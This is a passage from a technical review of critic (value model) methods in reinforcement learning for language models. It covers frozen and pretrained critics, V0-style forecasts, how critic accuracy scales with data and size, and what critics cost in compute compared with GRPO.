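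SAO and FlashREINFORCE therefore weight each token by its own ratio only. This corrects the choice of that token, but the text before and after it still comes from the old policy. Hu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the remaining error that grows with the square of the total drift over the answer. Their method discards a whole completion if its average drift is too large, whereas SAO drops individual tokens, which in the maths experiments were those with ratios outside 0.7 to 6.

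When Hu and colleagues applied their own drift limit to individual tokens, training went well at first but had collapsed by update 1,237. SAO remained stable for about 1,000 steps. SAO measures drift differently, so it may not have this problem, but the run may also have been too short to reveal it.

### Pretraining on several policies

Critic pretraining, which VC-PPO depended on, normally uses completions from the initial policy, but these can be a poor guide to how later policies will perform. In *S3AC* (2026), only 5.0% of the initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 gradient steps. A critic pretrained on the initial policy would learn that very long answers nearly always fail.

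*S3AC* compared such a critic with one pretrained on completions from policies of different strengths, using a 35-billion-parameter model. The broader data gave the second critic higher explained variance early in training. The gap narrowed as the first critic adapted, but the policy trained with the second critic learned faster and performed better after the same number of updates.

Mixing data from different policies also makes some targets wrong. In the running example, equal amounts of data from the old and new policies give an average target of 0.62 at the prompt, which is wrong for both. Mixing probably helps because the data covers more kinds of answers, but the critic still needs training to match the current policy.

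*T1* (2026), which describes training an agent to work in a command-line terminal, gets varied data in another way. The developers first train the critic alongside a policy that is also learning, then keep only the critic for the main run. Their comparison with a critic without this pretraining also changes the training data, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of pretraining. Venkatraman and colleagues also recommend pretraining critics on diverse policies, but they pretrained their own for only 20 steps and did not test the idea.

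A pretrained critic's early advantage may not last. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that a critic pretrained on 64 robot tasks started with a much higher success rate on new scenes and objects than one trained from scratch, but lost its lead within one iteration and then fell behind. The researchers suggest that pretraining may have left the network less able to learn. They varied the tasks rather than the policies, so the result isn't evidence against the *S3AC* approach, but it is a reason to keep checking a pretrained critic.

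### Freezing the critic: Decoupled Value Policy Optimization

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose training the critic once and never updating it (*Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, ICLR 2026). Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), is meant for training on preferences. They argue that training a critic on a reward model's scores adds no information, because no new feedback arrives after the preference data is collected. DVPO therefore trains a value model directly on that data, freezes it and uses it to train the policy. This removes the reward model but still requires preference labels, which normally come from people.

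No new labels arrive, but a value depends on the policy as well as the reward, and every new completion provides information about the policy. When the probability of step A rises to 0.9, V(x) goes from 0.5 to 0.74 while the labels stay the same, so the labels alone cannot determine both values. When a program checks the answers, the premise that no new feedback arrives is false, because the program provides new feedback on every completion.

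A second premise is that rewards hardly depend on the policy, since an answer is equally good whichever model wrote it. This is reasonable for finished answers but not for partial ones, as the circle problem shows.

The formal proof assumes that the frozen model and a critic derived from the reward model are both close to the true action values of the current policy. From this it follows that they give similar gradients, because two numbers close to a third are close to each other. But the proof assumes the hardest part, which is that a frozen model stays close while the policy changes. If the value after step B rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a frozen model that used to be exact is now off by 0.7.

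The value model is supposed to take sample answers from the policy as an extra input. Fresh samples could show how the policy has changed, which could answer this objection. But the training examples described in the paper contain only a prompt, a response and a score, and the paper later calls the model "policy-agnostic".

DVPO did well in practice despite the gaps in the argument. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, it scored 39.2 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 36.3 for PPO and 34.1 for GRPO. Starting from the 8-billion-parameter base model, it scored about the same as PPO (11.8 against 11.7) while using 23% less memory and 32% less time per step. These runs penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point, so the policy's values may not have changed enough for freezing the value function to matter. In the Llama3-8B-Instruct experiment, an existing reward model scored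 the training data, so DVPO still relied on a reward model, though not during policy training.

Huang and colleagues also report that their frozen value model identified the better of two answers 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for PPO's critic. The test favours the frozen model because the answers came from many different models, while PPO's critic had learned to predict the returns of one policy. The researchers acknowledge that a frozen value model may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggest updating it periodically.

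*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows more directly how a frozen critic ages. At intervals during several training runs, the researchers had it score 1,024 of the current policy's completions. In all but one run, its ability to rank successes above failures showed no significant decline. But even in healthy runs, the best cut-off between the two moved between 0.33 and 0.64, so the same score meant different things at different times. The exception was a run in which the share of completions that finished fell from 36% to 2%, leaving the critic to judge unfinished text it had not learned from. Scoring finished answers is the easy case for a frozen critic, because their correctness doesn't depend on the policy. (In-Context Value Learning avoided the problem by having its fixed critic score only one batch from the initial policy.)

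### Telling the critic which policy it is judging

V0 gives the critic a record of 256 prompts the policy recently attempted, each marked as solved or failed. A small language model turns the prompts into vectors. A network designed for small tables of data then uses the record to predict the chance of success on a new prompt. When the policy improves, the record changes, so the predictions can change without retraining.

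To train it, Zhang and colleagues collected about 247 checkpoints from GRPO runs of each of three models and estimated success rates from ten completions per prompt. One risk was that V0 would learn only how strong each policy was overall and ignore the prompt. Part of its loss therefore compares a solved prompt i with a failed prompt j from the same policy:

−log σ(s_i − s_j)

Here, s is the score V0 gives a prompt before converting it into a probability. Anything that depends only on the policy adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, so V0 can reduce this loss only by distinguishing between the prompts. A second term, cross-entropy, keeps the probabilities realistic.

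On prompts kept out of training, V0's AUC was between 0.69 and 0.71, against 0.51 to 0.56 for the retrained critic. V0 was even better at tracking progress. When two checkpoints had different success rates on the same prompt, it correctly predicted which was higher 80% to 90% of the time. In a separate test, its AUC rose with the length of the record, from 0.54 with 32 results to 0.71 with 256 and 0.73 with 512.

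V0 predicts values only for prompts, so it can replace a group baseline but cannot assign credit within an answer. Zhang and colleagues also used it to decide how many completions GRPO should sample for each prompt. This gave 50.2% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, compared with 44.6% when they allocated completions using success rates from the previous pass and 41.0% when every prompt got the same number. On MATH-500, using the previous pass's success rates worked slightly better than using V0 (90.9% against 90.4%).

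A critic can also receive information about the policy and keep training. *Bringing Value Models Back* reports that giving its critic the policy's size and recent success rate helped at every stage of training.

### Combining a forecast with a few completions

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, combine V0's forecast V with the average return m of k completions. They use rewards of −1 and 1. For rewards of 0 and 1, the equivalent rule is

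d = max(0, (m − V)² − 1/(4k))

w = d / (d + 1/(4k))

b = wm + (1 − w)V

The term 1/(4k) is the largest variance that m can have. If chance could easily explain the difference between m and V, w is 0 and the baseline b is the forecast. As the difference grows beyond that, b moves closer to the observed average.

Suppose the forecast is stuck at 0.5 after the value of the prompt has risen to 0.74. If three of four completions succeed, the rule still uses the forecast as the baseline. If all four succeed, w is 0.75 and the baseline is 0.875. Over all possible outcomes, the baseline's mean squared error is 0.047, about the same as the plain average's 0.048. With a correct forecast of 0.74, the error drops to 0.009, about four fifths lower than the plain average's.

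With four or eight completions per prompt, the method beat GRPO with 16. Both used the same total number of completions per step, so the smaller groups also covered more prompts, which may explain part of the gain. Another version starts with four completions and samples more, up to about 16, when the first four conflict with the forecast.

Training failed to converge with one or two completions per prompt. Zhang and colleagues explain that, with so few completions, the rule rejects good forecasts too often by chance. Bias may be another cause, because the combined baseline depends on the completion's own return. With one completion and a correct forecast of 0.74, a success leaves the baseline at 0.74, while a failure lowers it to 0.34. This shrinks the penalty for failure and reduces the average gradient for the first step from 0.054 to 0.032. Using the forecast alone would avoid this bias.

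The results are also little evidence of how well the forecasts would work for an unfamiliar policy, because V0's training data included earlier GRPO runs of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the policy model in these experiments, probably on the same set of maths problems.

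## How accuracy grows with data, model size and compute

A critic's predictions can be wrong for three main reasons. Luck affects the outcomes it learns from, its training prompts may be too few or too unlike the current one, and its network may be unable to work out the value however much data it gets. Which of these errors shrinks depends on what the developers scale up:

| What grows | Error it mainly reduces |
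|---|---|
| Number of prompts | Poor coverage of problems, and luck |
| Completions per prompt | Luck in the outcomes for those prompts |
| Continuations per prefix | Luck in the target for that one prefix |
| Critic size | Limits of the network |
| Completions shown to the critic | Missing knowledge of this prompt and this policy |

### Why extra completions cannot replace new prompts

Suppose a critic has to learn how often solutions recover from a certain kind of mistake. On half of all problems the policy recovers 80% of the time, on the other half 20%, and the critic cannot tell the two kinds of problem apart. The best prediction is then 0.5. An estimate from n prompts with m completions each has a variance of

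0.09/n + 0.16/(nm)

The first term depends on which problems happen to be in the training set, and the second on the luck of each completion. Extra completions shrink only the second:

| Prompts | Completions per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.033 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.030 |

A thousand prompts with one completion each beat a hundred prompts with any number of completions. In the V0 experiments, the retrained critics ranked familiar prompts well but new ones at close to chance, which is an extreme case of poor coverage.

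Several completions of one prompt are still useful for comparing steps, because the prompt's difficulty cancels out. If a step has the same small effect on every problem, comparing completions with and without it on the same prompts estimates that effect with 36% less variance than comparing them across different prompts.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also favours new prompts. It derives a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a policy trained on human preferences can do on new data than on its training data. For a fixed number of completions, the bound strongly favours spreading them over more prompts. The main exception is when prompts take a lot of compute to read, because the model reads each prompt only once however many completions it writes. The best number of completions per prompt grows as the 2/3 power of the ratio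 between the compute for reading a prompt and the compute for writing a completion, so a ratio eight times higher means four times as many completions. For a short question with a 20,000-token answer, reading the prompt only once saves a negligible share of the compute.

In policy-training experiments, however, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of completions per problem rises with the compute available for sampling and then levels off. On fixed hardware, the number of distinct problems in each batch matters less than the number of completions per problem. This doesn't contradict the calculation above, because a policy trained for many steps sees new problems in later batches even if each batch contains only a few, whereas a critic trained once on a fixed dataset sees only the problems in that dataset.

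### Scaling the Length Value Model

To see how the Length Value Model scales, Zhang and colleagues trained critics of five sizes and measured their average error when predicting length from the prompt alone:

| Type of prompt | 1.5B critic | 3B critic | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 17.0% | 13.6% | 11.0% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| Code | 29.0% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 17.0% | 14.9% |
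| General instructions | 33.0% | 27.2% | 23.0% | 19.8% | 17.1% |

Every increase in model size reduced the error, but on maths most of the gain came early. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters cut the error by 35% on maths and 33% on code, while going from 7 to 32 billion cut it by 11% on maths and 24% on code. Part of the levelling off may come from the test. The reference length for each prompt is based on 64 completions, and if their lengths typically vary by half the mean, the reference is off by about 5% on average, which limits how low any critic's measured error can go.

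Zhang and colleagues also varied the training data, using up to about 100,000 prompts from each of three collections and up to 16 completions per prompt. Error on held-out data fell as they added prompts or completions per prompt. They varied the two separately, so the results do not show how best to divide a fixed number of completions among prompts. The experiments also measured only prediction error, since nobody trained a policy with these critics.

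### Do larger critics judge correctness better?

*Bringing Value Models Back* found, by contrast, that ordinary critics predicted correctness with nearly the same average error at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained the critics to predict the success of a fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, with ten random seeds per size. They tested them on 14,190 partial solutions to 1,024 problems, using 16 continuations of each partial solution as the reference. The error varied sharply from seed to seed. Critics that reasoned in writing before giving a value had lower errors at every size, kept improving as they grew and varied much less between seeds.

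The paper attributes the lack of improvement with size to the limits of predicting a value in a single pass. But the Length Value Model also predicts in a single pass, and it improved with size. The two results are consistent if length depends mostly on the type of question, which a model can recognise in a single pass, while judging correctness requires checking the argument.

The flat curve may have a simpler explanation in how the critics were trained. The critics with 8 and 14 billion parameters did best at the lowest learning rate and the largest number of steps tried, so even lower rates and longer training might have helped. They also had much less data. At the batch size used in the paper's policy runs, 200 steps come to about 205,000 completions, compared with up to 4.7 million in the Length Value Model's scaling experiments. A large critic may need more outcomes before its extra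 capacity is useful, so the flat curve is weak evidence of a hard limit.

### Critics smaller than the policy

A critic can be smaller than the policy it helps train. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) paired policies with much smaller critics from the same Qwen3 family. A critic with 0.6 billion (0.6B) parameters helped an 8B policy improve, though less than a full-size critic did. A 1.7B critic also worked with the 8B policy but failed with a 14B policy, which trained successfully with a 4B critic.

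Two 1.7B critics also worked with the 14B policy when their predictions were averaged and their training data was different. If each critic's error has variance σ² and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Critics that start from the same pretrained model and train on the same completions make almost the same errors, so the error correlation ρ is close to 1 and averaging their predictions barely improves accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore split each prompt's completions between the critics, so that both train on every prompt but with different outcomes.

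It is not obvious why averaging two critics trained on separate halves of the data should beat one critic trained on all of it. Averaging two averages of 16 outcomes gives the same number as averaging all 32, so splitting the data does not reduce sampling noise any further. The gain would have to come from reducing errors that the networks themselves introduce, such as those caused by memorising individual completions. Using more than two critics brought little further benefit.

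Liu and colleagues trained an 8B policy with two critics and found that the policy's best score rose steadily as the critics got larger. They measured the policy's score, not the error in the critics' predicted values, so their result does not necessarily conflict with the flat error curve in *Bringing Value Models Back*. Their critics also had to follow a changing policy, and larger critics may simply adapt faster.

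The full method beat GRPO by about three points on average with the 14B policy, but it also changes the policy update. It ignores the advantages at the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most, and it stops encouraging variety at the 20% where they disagree most. In separate tests with smaller models, these changes added about six and seven points, respectively, so the lead over GRPO is weak evidence of how accurate the small critics were. The savings from using small critics are clearer. Peak memory was about 20% lower than with a full-size critic, and each training step was about 20 seconds faster.

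### More completions in the critic's context

For In-Context Value Learning, Manvi and colleagues trained one critic to read up to 32 other completions of the same problem, then varied the number k on problems from AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. The critic's cross-entropy loss followed a power law:

loss ∝ k^(−0.16)

Doubling k multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.16) = 0.895, a reduction of about 10%. By this formula, going from 1 completion to 32 cuts the loss by 43%, and halving the loss takes 76 times as many completions.

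The loss curve cannot fall to zero, because the outcome is still uncertain when the critic makes its prediction. In the running example, even an exact critic has a cross-entropy of 0.69 at the prompt and 0.50 after the first step. The avoidable error, which is the loss above this minimum, therefore falls by a larger percentage than the total loss. If the minimum is 0.40 and the loss drops from 0.60 to 0.54, the total loss falls by 10%, while the avoidable error falls from 0.20 to 0.14, or by 30%.

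The main demand on compute is the length of the context. If all 32 completions reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, the critic would have to process about a million tokens. Manvi and colleagues spread this compute over more training examples by training the critic on 24 of the 32 completions in a single pass. A method that already samples groups needs no extra compute to generate the completions, but it does need extra compute for the critic to process them.

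### A small critic trained on millions of solutions

Wang and colleagues trained the critic for value-guided search on 2.5 million solutions to about 45,000 problems, more than 30 billion tokens in total. The critic has only 1.5 billion parameters, and a model of the same size wrote the endings it learned from. They then used it to guide models of three sizes on four maths competitions:

| Model writing the answers | Generations per problem | Majority vote | Search with the critic |
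|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

The critic remained useful for a model nearly five times its size, but the gain almost disappeared with the largest model, at 14B. On AIME 2025, search lowered that model's accuracy from 67.0% to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that its reasoning was too different from the critic's training data. The training targets are also wrong for the 14B model because they measure how often the 1.5B model succeeds, so more completions from the 1.5B model would not help. The smaller number of generations may also explain some of the decline.

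Suitable data seems to have mattered more than model size. When two 7B process reward models guided the 1.5B model, its accuracy reached only 40.2% and 41.6%, probably because the reward models had not learned to judge such long reasoning. With a 1.5B reward model trained on pairs of answers from the same dataset, accuracy reached 42.3%. All these gains come from searching with a fixed policy, so they do not show that the critic would improve a policy during training.

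### What a critic costs

*Bringing Value Models Back* estimates compute with a standard approximation. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. GRPO writes each token, reads it again to compute its probability and trains on it, for a total of ten. A critic of the same size as the policy reads each token and trains on it, which adds eight. The paper's assumptions give these totals per training iteration, relative to GRPO:

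| Method | Text generated | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 1.8 |
| GenAC, whose critic reasons in writing | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Four continuations from every 120th token | 35 | 7.8 |

For the same amount of generated text, a group method could write 35 completions for each one that the last method evaluates. The gap in compute is smaller because the policy never trains on the continuations. GenAC needs much less compute if its critic judges each answer less often. With five assessments per answer, its estimated compute falls to 2.1 times that of GRPO, only slightly above that of PPO.

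By these estimates, a full-size critic used as a baseline has to lower the gradient's variance by about 44% to break even, because a group method with 1.8 times the compute could get the same reduction by averaging its gradient over 1.8 times as many completions. After the first step of the running example, even an exact critic lowers the mean squared advantage by only 36%, from 0.25 to 0.16, compared with an exact baseline for the prompt. The reduction is larger later in the answer, when the outcome is nearly settled.

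Small critics can offset the compute they add with a much smaller reduction in variance than large critics need. Two 1.7B critics that each train on half the completions of a 14B policy add only about 12% to GRPO's compute, which an 11% reduction in variance would offset. Using smaller critics is therefore one of the most promising ways to reduce the added compute, provided that they are accurate enough.

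These estimates leave out memory and are only a rough guide to time. With a 7B model, VinePPO's iterations took 1.9 times as long as PPO's, but the estimate above implies a factor of 4.3 even with fewer continuations per step. Much of the difference is probably because VinePPO's answers were shorter than the estimate assumes.

### What the published comparisons hold equal

Most comparisons of policies give each method the same number of completions or training steps and let the compute differ:

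| Source | What it measured | What was equal | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Policy accuracy | Training steps and completions | Compute |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | Policy's training reward | Completions | Hardware, for critics against the group mean |
| Manvi and colleagues | Policy accuracy | New completions | Earlier data and critic training |
| Liu and colleagues | Policy accuracy | Batch size | Memory, time and the policy update |
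| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of search | Generations per problem | Compute for the critic, under 1% of generation |

VinePPO compares methods by total training time, which comes closer to matching compute. Venkatraman and colleagues also used identical hardware to compare plain and informed critics, but their comparison does not show whether a critic is worth the extra compute.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, the gains in accuracy were small compared with the extra compute. Including the initial training of the critics, GenAC used about 4.5 times as much compute as GRPO, and VC-PPO about 2.1 times as much. GRPO averaged 50.0% and VC-PPO 50.9% over three runs each, while GenAC reached 51.9% in a single run. The paper reports that GenAC kept improving after the other methods had levelled off, so training GRPO for longer might not close the gap. Larger groups or more prompts per step might,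 but the researchers did not test GRPO with the extra compute.

Venkatraman and colleagues doubt that much larger groups would help methods that use the group mean as a baseline more than methods that use a critic. Going from 8 to 16 completions per prompt makes the group mean only modestly more accurate and halves the number of distinct prompts in a batch. Averaging over more completions also reduces noise, but a method with a critic gets the same benefit. This argument assumes a fixed batch size. Their experiments used two extra machines for the critic, one to train it and one to serve its predictions. A group method could use those machines for a larger batch, with more completions per prompt and the same number of prompts. *IsoCompute Playbook* suggests that the best group size depends on the compute budget, so a fair comparison would have to retune it with the extra machines included.
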